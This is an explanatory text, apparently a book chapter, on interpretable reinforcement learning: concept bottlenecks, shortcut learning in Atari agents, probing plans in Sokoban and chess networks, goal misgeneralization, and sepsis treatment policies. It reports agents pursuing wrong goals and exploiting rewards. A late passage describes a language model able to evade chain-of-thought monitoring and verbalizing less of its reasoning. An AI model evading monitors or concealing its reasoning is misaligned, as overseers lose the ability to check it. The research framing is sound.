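A reader can follow a decision tree with three tests, but learns nothing from a test of whether the pixel in row 34, column 61 is brighter than 120. That pixel might show the ball in one frame and the background in the next, and shifting the whole scene one pixel sideways could change the result without changing anything that matters in the game. Most of the readable policies above avoided this problem by using quantities such as position and velocity as inputs.

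A concept bottleneck gets meaningful inputs from an image. One part of the model, $g$, turns the state into a list of named quantities, called concepts. Another part, $f$, chooses the action from that list alone:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

Koh and colleagues (2020) made the first systematic study of the idea, for image classifiers. A bird classifier of this kind might first estimate traits such as wing colour, then use them to identify the species. In an agent, if the function $f$ from concepts to actions is a small decision tree, a person can follow each step of the decision. If $f$ is a neural network, the person knows which concepts it received but not how it combined them.

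### From the screen to an action

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) that play Atari games in stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as type, colour, and position in the current and previous frames.
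2. Fixed formulas compute relations from these properties, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from the properties and relations.
4. VIPER copies this network into a decision tree.

At one point in the game Skiing, the decision tree steers right because the signed distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

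Trees need the relations between objects more than networks do. In Pong, for example, the right move depends on whether the ball is above the agent's paddle. A tree can check this with a single test if vertical distance is one of the concepts, but it needs many tests to approximate the comparison from the two heights alone. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Agents that kept the neural network did noticeably worse in only one, since a network can compute distances itself.

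But the number of relations grows quickly with the number of objects. Twenty objects form 190 pairs, and each pair can have several relations. A person can therefore remove concepts that a game doesn't need. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, for example, but in Ms Pac-Man it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones. In Seaquest, removing concepts cut training time from 25 hours to about nine.

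The "guided" agents below learned with a reduced set of concepts and, in Kangaroo and Skiing, with extra rewards.

| Game | Network that sees pixels | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
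| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as deep agents. This holds for most of their comparisons, but their networks had trained for only 20 million frames. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained a network with the same algorithm for 200 million frames, and it scored 13,525 in Kangaroo. SCoBots might also improve with more training, so the table doesn't show which approach would be better after longer training. It also doesn't show how readable the trees are. Delfosse and colleagues illustrate single paths through them and leave shallower trees to future work.

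### The wrong paddle in Pong

When the researchers read a path through the tree of an unguided Pong agent, they found that the agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so an agent that stays level with that paddle is nearly level with the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%.

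Networks trained on pixels had learned a similar shortcut, but their saliency maps did not reveal it. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a good player would watch. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. The ball was still visible, yet both the networks and the SCoBots dropped to the level of random play, which scores about −20.7 in ordinary Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21.

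As with the tunnels in Breakout, the maps may have correctly marked what affected the networks' output, but they couldn't show that the agents would fail without the opponent. The researchers could read from the tree which relation it used, and this gave them a specific hypothesis to test on the networks as well.

Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test, because the agents had never seen a screen without it and might have failed for that reason alone. Blüml and colleagues kept the opponent visible but froze it whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This makes the game no harder, since the agent still only has to return the ball. A standard deep Q-network fell from 19 points to −15, and three of the other five networks fell by more than 30 points. The exception was IMPALA, which uses a larger network and a different training method and fell only from 9 to 6. These results are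 stronger evidence that most of the networks relied on the opponent's movement.

To correct the SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. It could no longer aim away from the opponent, but it won points with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. Giving agents an extra reward for staying level with the ball instead also stopped them from depending on the opponent.

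Removing a concept is a much more precise correction than retraining a pixel network and hoping it learns something else. But someone has to recognise the shortcut first, and a tree that includes the opponent's paddle looks reasonable to a reader who assumes the agent is aiming its shots.

### When the reward is at fault

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. These agents have learned what the reward encourages, whereas the Pong agent mistook one cue for another.

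Delfosse and colleagues therefore changed the reward instead of removing a concept. They used the objects' positions to work out which floor the kangaroo was on, and rewarded the agent for moving left or right towards the next way up and for climbing. The guided agents then completed the level every time. The unguided SCoBots scored fairly well without completing it, so anyone looking only at the score would have missed the problem.

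Named concepts make such rewards easy to write, but the rewards can still be hard to get right. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. The method also doesn't require a readable policy, since a developer who has the objects' positions could use the same reward to train an ordinary network.

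### Easier versions of familiar games

Blüml and colleagues looked for similar failures across many games. Their tool, HackAtari, changes the console's memory while a game runs and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. Most variations make the game easier or only change its appearance. Failure at an easier game is more surprising than failure at a harder one, where the agent may simply lack the skill.

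They tested six types of network that learn from pixels, along with SCoBots and other object-based agents, on 32 variations of 17 games. None of the agents had trained on the variations. To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited people online and kept the data of 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15.

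The table compares a pixel network, an object-based network whose input image marks only where the objects are, and the human participants. Each cell gives the score before and after the change.

| Change | Pixel network | Object-mask network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | −3 → −1 |
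| Pong: opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 | 997 → 674 |

Describing the game with object masks solved the problem with colours, because the masks don't contain colour. This helped in Pong but not in Freeway, Frostbite or Kangaroo, where the change to the game affected how the objects behave. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. Stopping the cars makes this trivial for a person, but an object-based agent can still learn a strategy that works only while the cars keep moving.

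SCoBots held up best, though their overall score relative to expert human players fell by 20%. They lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people also played. But Blüml and colleagues found large drops for all the object-based agents in most of the variations that changed the gameplay, and they conclude that using objects helps but is not enough.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games, did slightly worse in one and clearly worse in Ms Pac-Man. These comparisons measure change relative to each player's own starting point. With $M$ for a player's score and $R$ for the score of random play, the change is

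$$\frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. Relative to that baseline, people improved by 55% and the pixel network declined by 85%. But people still lost the changed game by 12 points on average, only 3 points better than the network. The human gains may be partly due to practice, since everyone played the changed version last. The sample was also small, with only eight or nine people per game. These limitations can't explain all of the gap, because in several games people's scores rose several times over while the agents' fell almost to zero.

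The drops also come from different kinds of fault. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo takes away the agents' main source of points, so their score of zero reflects the reward problem that Delfosse and colleagues had found. Unlike the Pong agents, which relied on a single misleading cue, agents in other games may fail because they have never encountered a stationary car or ice block. Blüml and colleagues call all of these failures shortcut learning, but identifying the shortcut in each game would require further tests like those in Pong.

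### Errors in the list of objects

Both studies gave SCoBots nearly perfect object lists, which software read from the game's memory. Lists made from a robot's camera would be less reliable. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse detector by leaving out 5% of objects and shifting positions at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

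These agents used neural networks to choose actions, so the result may not carry over to trees, which switch abruptly at each threshold. Suppose the Skiing agent's true distance from the left flag is 14 pixels, just below the tree's threshold of 15. With that much noise in both positions, the measured distance would exceed 15 pixels in about 41% of frames, and the tree would take the wrong branch in those frames. Its rules would be just as readable, but anyone explaining a particular turn would have to check whether the tree had received the right distance.

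Other tasks don't divide neatly into objects. In Ms Pac-Man's maze, a ghost 10 pixels away may be harmless if a wall separates it from the player, but the distance between the two characters doesn't account for the wall. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts would have to be extended to cover mazes and platforms, perhaps with a pathfinding method.

### What the labels cost

If no software can read the concepts from memory, the model has to learn them from labelled examples. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier work on concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning assumed a label for every state the agent met during training. This took between 1 and 15 million labels in their five test environments. At ten seconds per frame, a person would need more than three years of nonstop work to label 10 million frames.

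Labelling a few thousand frames at the start doesn't solve the problem, because the state distribution changes as the agent learns. An untrained agent sees mostly the early part of a game, so the concept model gets little practice on the situations that a skilled agent reaches. LICORICE spreads the labels over several rounds. In each round, it:

1. runs the current policy and keeps a random selection of states, so that the candidates aren't long runs of nearly identical frames;
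2. trains several concept models and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most;
3. trains the concept part $g$ on all the labels so far;
4. freezes $g$ and trains the action part $f$ by reinforcement learning.

For a concept with separate categories, disagreement is the share of models that don't give the most common answer. If three of five models classify a door as open and two as closed, the disagreement is 0.4. If all five agree, it is zero, and a label would probably add little.

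LICORICE reached almost the maximum reward with 300 to 500 labels in three simple environments, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. In a version of cart-pole played from images, it reached 100% of the maximum, but only 53% when it used all its labels in a single round. The labels came from the games' own software, so the experiments don't include the mistakes that tired people would make. The part that chose actions was also a neural network, so these policies have named inputs but no readable rule.

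Ye and colleagues also used the named inputs to correct the agent while it was running. They added errors to the concepts, which reduced the reward, and then corrected them one at a time. The reward recovered as they corrected more of them. In a task where the agent has to unlock a door, correcting only the concept for whether the door was open changed the agent's action. Someone supervising an agent could use such corrections to override a mistake or to find out which concept a decision depends on.

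### Letting a model choose and label the concepts

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, could do some of this labelling. Ye and colleagues replaced the perfect labels with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple grid worlds, but less than 25% in cart-pole, Boxing and Pong. GPT-4o had particular trouble with exact positions and with quantities such as speed, which take several frames to measure. It dates from 2024, so newer models would probably make fewer errors.

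*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) also has such models choose the concepts. Its method, iTRACE, gives a model a short description of the environment and some example images, and asks which features matter. For Skiing, the answer included the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed. A second model writes code to extract these features from an image that another program has segmented. The researchers request the code 50 times and keep the version whose output is most common. Because this code is about 20,000 times too slow for training, they train a small neural network to imitate it. A decision tree then learns to act on the network's output.

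In Skiing, a grid world and a driving simulation, the trees came close to networks that learned from pixels, and did better than networks given the same features. But errors in the steps that produce a feature can make its name misleading. In some of the example images for Skiing, the model labelled decorations as part of the skier or missed the skier. The vote among 50 programs picks the most common answer, which may be wrong. The accuracy figures for the small network measure its agreement with the generated code, not with the true positions. A person who reads "distance to the gate" in the tree can't tell from the tree whether the number is right. The paper did not test whether people understood the trees.

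Concepts chosen automatically may also be the wrong ones. A model asked what matters in Pong could reasonably include the opponent's paddle, and an agent could then learn the same shortcut. A person reviewing the list has to know the task well enough to notice which concepts are missing and which could mislead.

Some researchers accept that the concepts will be unreliable. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model's concepts only as hints during training. The agent learns to reconstruct them from the image and earns extra reward for doing so accurately, which steers it towards relevant objects. A real robot arm trained this way succeeded in 80% of attempts at a manipulation task. But the policy doesn't have to base its decisions on the concepts, so they help the agent learn without explaining its actions. For image classifiers, *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) refines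 a vision-language model's concepts with a small number of annotations.

### Information that slips through

A concept layer can also carry information that its concept names don't describe. Suppose a model represents "the door is open" by a number between 0 and 1. A person would read both 0.91 and 0.97 as "open", but the action network could treat them differently, and the model might learn during training to use the gap to encode where the key is. Researchers call this leakage. It is studied as a topic of its own in work on image classifiers, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites several papers devoted to it.

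The way a policy learns its concepts affects the risk. Some earlier methods trained both parts of the model together on a combined loss,

$$L = L^{\text{RL}} + \lambda_C L^{C}$$

where $L^{\text{RL}}$ rewards good actions, $L^{C}$ penalises wrong concepts and $\lambda_C$ sets the balance. If $\lambda_C$ is small, the model can gain more by hiding useful information in the concept values than it loses by making them slightly inaccurate. LICORICE removes this incentive by freezing the concept part while the action part learns, although the frozen values may still contain extra information by accident. Another design adds a side channel that deliberately passes unnamed information to the action part. This can make up for missing concepts, but the named ones then no longer account for the whole decision.

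SCoBots have no side channel and calculate relations with fixed formulas, so training can't change what a relation means. Even so, the Pong agent got the ball's height from a correctly named concept, the distance between the paddles. That distance indicated where the ball was only because of how the game moves the opponent. Checking the concept layer alone would not have found this, because the correlation was in the game.

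## Looking for goals and plans inside the network

A concept bottleneck makes a network decide from quantities that people have chosen. Researchers can instead leave the network unchanged and look for quantities it has learned to compute. This doesn't reduce performance, which matters in games such as Seaquest, where Kohler and colleagues found no readable policy that solved the task. It might also reveal what goal an agent has and whether it has a plan, neither of which appears in its inputs.

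### Reading activations, then changing them

When a network processes an observation, each layer produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as which way the agent will turn. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score,

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe does well on new episodes, the activations contain the information.

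The network may still not use that information. Suppose exercise lowers a patient's glucose, and an insulin agent's activations record the glucose reading. A probe could then predict recent exercise fairly well, even if the agent's dose depends only on glucose. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour follows. The simplest way is to add the probe's own weights:

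$$g' = g + w_k$$

If the weights for "turn left" are (2, −1) and the activations are (0.5, 1.5), the score for "turn left" is −0.5. After the change, the activations are (2.5, 0.5) and the score is 4.5. An agent that relies on this information should now be more likely to turn left.

An intervention without a probe is hard to interpret, because a large enough change to the activations can disrupt any network. The probe gives researchers a specific prediction to test. They can also make random changes of the same size to see how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

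### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays the game well without a built-in search or a built-in model of how moves change the board. It solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move. This looks like planning, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

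Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in the network's activations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 activations for every square of the board. They trained probes to predict, from one square's activations, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square or the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. These probes did much better than similar probes that saw only the board, so they weren't simply computing the answers from the board.

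The predictions for the whole board formed paths linking boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded paths came to match its later moves more closely.

To test whether the agent used these paths, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the "never" weights to squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

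| Layer | Agent walks the long way | Same, random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights also worked in about 30% of levels in most conditions, with large differences between attempts, so disruption may explain part of the success. The box interventions in the last layer give the clearest evidence, because random weights almost never worked there.

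Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a similar network, using difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones and trying to change single moves. They also made the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's score to a chosen value. The table gives the share of interventions that changed the agent's action as intended, and each probe's F1 score, which combines how often its positive predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds.

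| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Intervention worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Three of the probes predicted future events reasonably or moderately well but had little effect on behaviour. From the predictions alone, a researcher could have concluded that the agent uses a record of its next box in these activations to choose that box. Only the box directions had a strong effect, though the agent still seemed to resist pushes that would trap a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5% for boxes but reached only 20.7% for the agent's own moves.

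Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent's own path in over 90% of levels. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. In the specially designed levels, both routes led to a solution, and the researchers kept blocking the short one at every step. In the harder levels, the intervention altered a single move and left the rest of the plan in place, so the two often conflicted.

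The decoded plan also explained why the agent started some levels by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to walk in circles to gain time for computation, which a saliency map or a video of the episode could not have shown.

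### How the network builds the plan

Probes locate information but don't show how the network computes it. Part of the same team worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They inspected all 96 channels, each of which holds one activation per square, and found that many could be read without a probe. If a box is going to move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its path and a "right" channel on the next two.

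The network's weights extend these paths step by step:

1. The input activates channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights spread each activation to the neighbouring square in the channel's direction, or into a channel for a different direction where the path has to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
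4. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels identified as holding paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. Directly changing the box channels altered the agent's action in 86.3% of attempts, slightly more often than the earlier probe did. Changing the channels that track the agent's own moves did so in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. The channels for the agent's own path matter only when it isn't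 pushing a box, which helps explain why they had less effect than the box channels.

Their account also led to a successful prediction. On large boards, long paths tend to fade before they connect. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The researchers found that the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects a box to a target sooner. Training penalizes every step, but the path activations don't measure a route's length. By exploiting this, the researchers could make the agent choose the longer route. The explanation that the agent took the shorter route "to save steps" therefore fits the training reward but misdescribes how the network selects a route.

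It is less settled whether the network searches in the usual sense of generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search this way. In 2025 they showed two routes competing inside the network and argued that the activations resemble Q-values in some respects. Both results fit a network that compares routes without calculating each route's return.

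### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network itself looks ahead. The network has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban agent, and also keeps separate activations for each square.

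The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker network doesn't. In each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that altered the best move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced one square's activations with those from the changed board. This technique, activation patching, tests whether information on that square affects the output.

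In a typical puzzle, White moves, Black replies and White moves again. The square where White's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Patching that square in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average. A probe identified White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

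Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square through one of its 4,096 numbers. Setting this number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that have one clearly best line and that the network solved, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this behavior varies greatly between positions.

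The network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. Patching and probing gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move.

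Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play. They changed the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. But on a broader set of puzzles, the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than stop later layers from overriding a solution already found. It may also make the network more likely to attack, which helps in puzzles. Either way, someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions.

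### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In these studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, instead tried to find ideas in the chess program AlphaZero that people might not have. They compared positions along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with positions along lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated them:

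$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $v$ favours a concept that involves few activations. Reversing the inequality finds concepts for outcomes that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece.

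Many of these directions fitted only one position or matched familiar ideas. The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it taught another network to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did.

Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

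| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four players improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The study had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to its style or from easier puzzles in the last stage. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

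The grandmasters learned the concepts from example positions because each concept was a direction in the network's activations, with no description in words. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, but this is their interpretation of the positions. A person may learn to choose the same moves as a network without learning how the network chooses them.

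### Which goal did the agent learn?

A plan shows how an agent will pursue a goal, but the goal may not be the one its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. They still avoided enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skills but used them for a different goal.

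As with the Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle, ordinary play couldn't reveal the problem, because going right always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

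Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent's goal was to move right or to move to the wall at the end, and the results supported moving right. They also report that the part of the network that estimates value had learned a different, location-based substitute for the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates could therefore have been wrong.

In a related experiment, agents learned to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to cheese that was always near the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested one of these agents in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting "cheese". A simple model that used three distances between the cheese, the corner and the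 fork was right 82.4% of the time. The agent seems to have learned both goals, and tends to choose the cheese when it is close.

The researchers then looked inside the network and found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that were active at the cheese's location. To test these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with activations from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

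Changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a place with no cheese. This worked best when the place was near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit to the activations, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's location.

These channels help explain how the agent pursues the goal its designers intended. The researchers learned less about its tendency to head for the corner, which caused the failures. They calculated a change to the activations that drew the agent towards the corner, but applying it in reverse didn't make the agent less likely to go there. In both CoinRun and the maze, researchers discovered the wrong goal by moving the reward and watching what the agent did. These experiments don't show that internal analysis could have revealed it without that test.

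### From small agents to language models

The Sokoban work is detailed enough to predict how the agent will behave when someone changes its weights. Even so, 21 of the network's 96 channels remain unexplained, though it has only about 1.3 million parameters. In the much larger chess network, researchers have identified important parts of the look-ahead but can't describe the whole algorithm.

Board games also make this work easier because researchers can match activations to squares and know in advance what a plan would look like. A network that reads medical records or text has no such layout, and its goals may not correspond to anything researchers would think to probe for. Taufeeque and colleagues note that studies of language models usually explain simpler algorithms, and that some of the most extensive explanations apply only to the particular prompts tested. Developers can't yet use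 these methods to list all of a large agent's goals.

Language models seem easier to examine for goals and plans, because developers train many of them by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model reads its own earlier text as it continues, so this reasoning can help produce the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But a network can also compute things that it never writes down, as the Sokoban agent does with its plans, so a fluent, plausible chain of thought may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

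Recent evidence suggests that developers can't always rely on monitoring a model's chain of thought. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model could evade such monitoring, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which it was told to. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

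These tests measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, a narrower question than whether the reasoning is faithful. A model's text could expose every act of sabotage and still omit why the model preferred one ordinary answer to another. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now". It also reports that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors, so a monitor has less to read.

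## Sepsis treatment as a test case

Researchers can't rerun a patient's illness, so they have to judge a treatment policy mainly from records of what doctors chose to do. This has long made it hard to evaluate policies for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the infection and give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill a patient, and nobody knows the best doses for each person.

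### The AI Clinician

The best-known system, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of both. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it in these steps:

1. They took records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston, with 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps.
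2. A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar measurements. Each group became a state, and death and discharge were two more.
3. They divided each treatment into five levels, from none to the highest quarter of doses, which gave 25 possible actions.
4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
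5. They set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. No reward came before the end of the record.
6. They used policy iteration, an algorithm that alternately evaluates a policy and improves it, to find the best action in each state.

The researchers did this with 500 clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower bound. They then tested it on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to those the policy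 recommended.

These results suggested a large benefit. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the system's advice, cites an estimate that such models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

### A simple table with unreadable states

The AI Clinician's finished policy is a 750-row table rather than a neural network. Each row gives one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor. The diabetes policy by Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues was also a table, but its rows described patients in terms a doctor would use, such as active people with low alcohol use. The AI Clinician's rows describe numbered states, such as "state 517", which are groups of similar measurements with no clinical name.

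To find the right row by hand, a doctor would have to compare the patient with the centres of all 750 clusters, which together contain about 36,000 numbers, though looking up the dose afterwards is easy. The policy therefore has a simple form but fails Lipton's test of simulatability.

The states also depend on chance. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted sepsis records into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies matched the first on 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, the match fell to 14%. The AI Clinician has more clusters, so its figure could differ. Still, "the patient is in state 517" is a weak reason for a dose if another run of the same algorithm might well have recommended something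 else.

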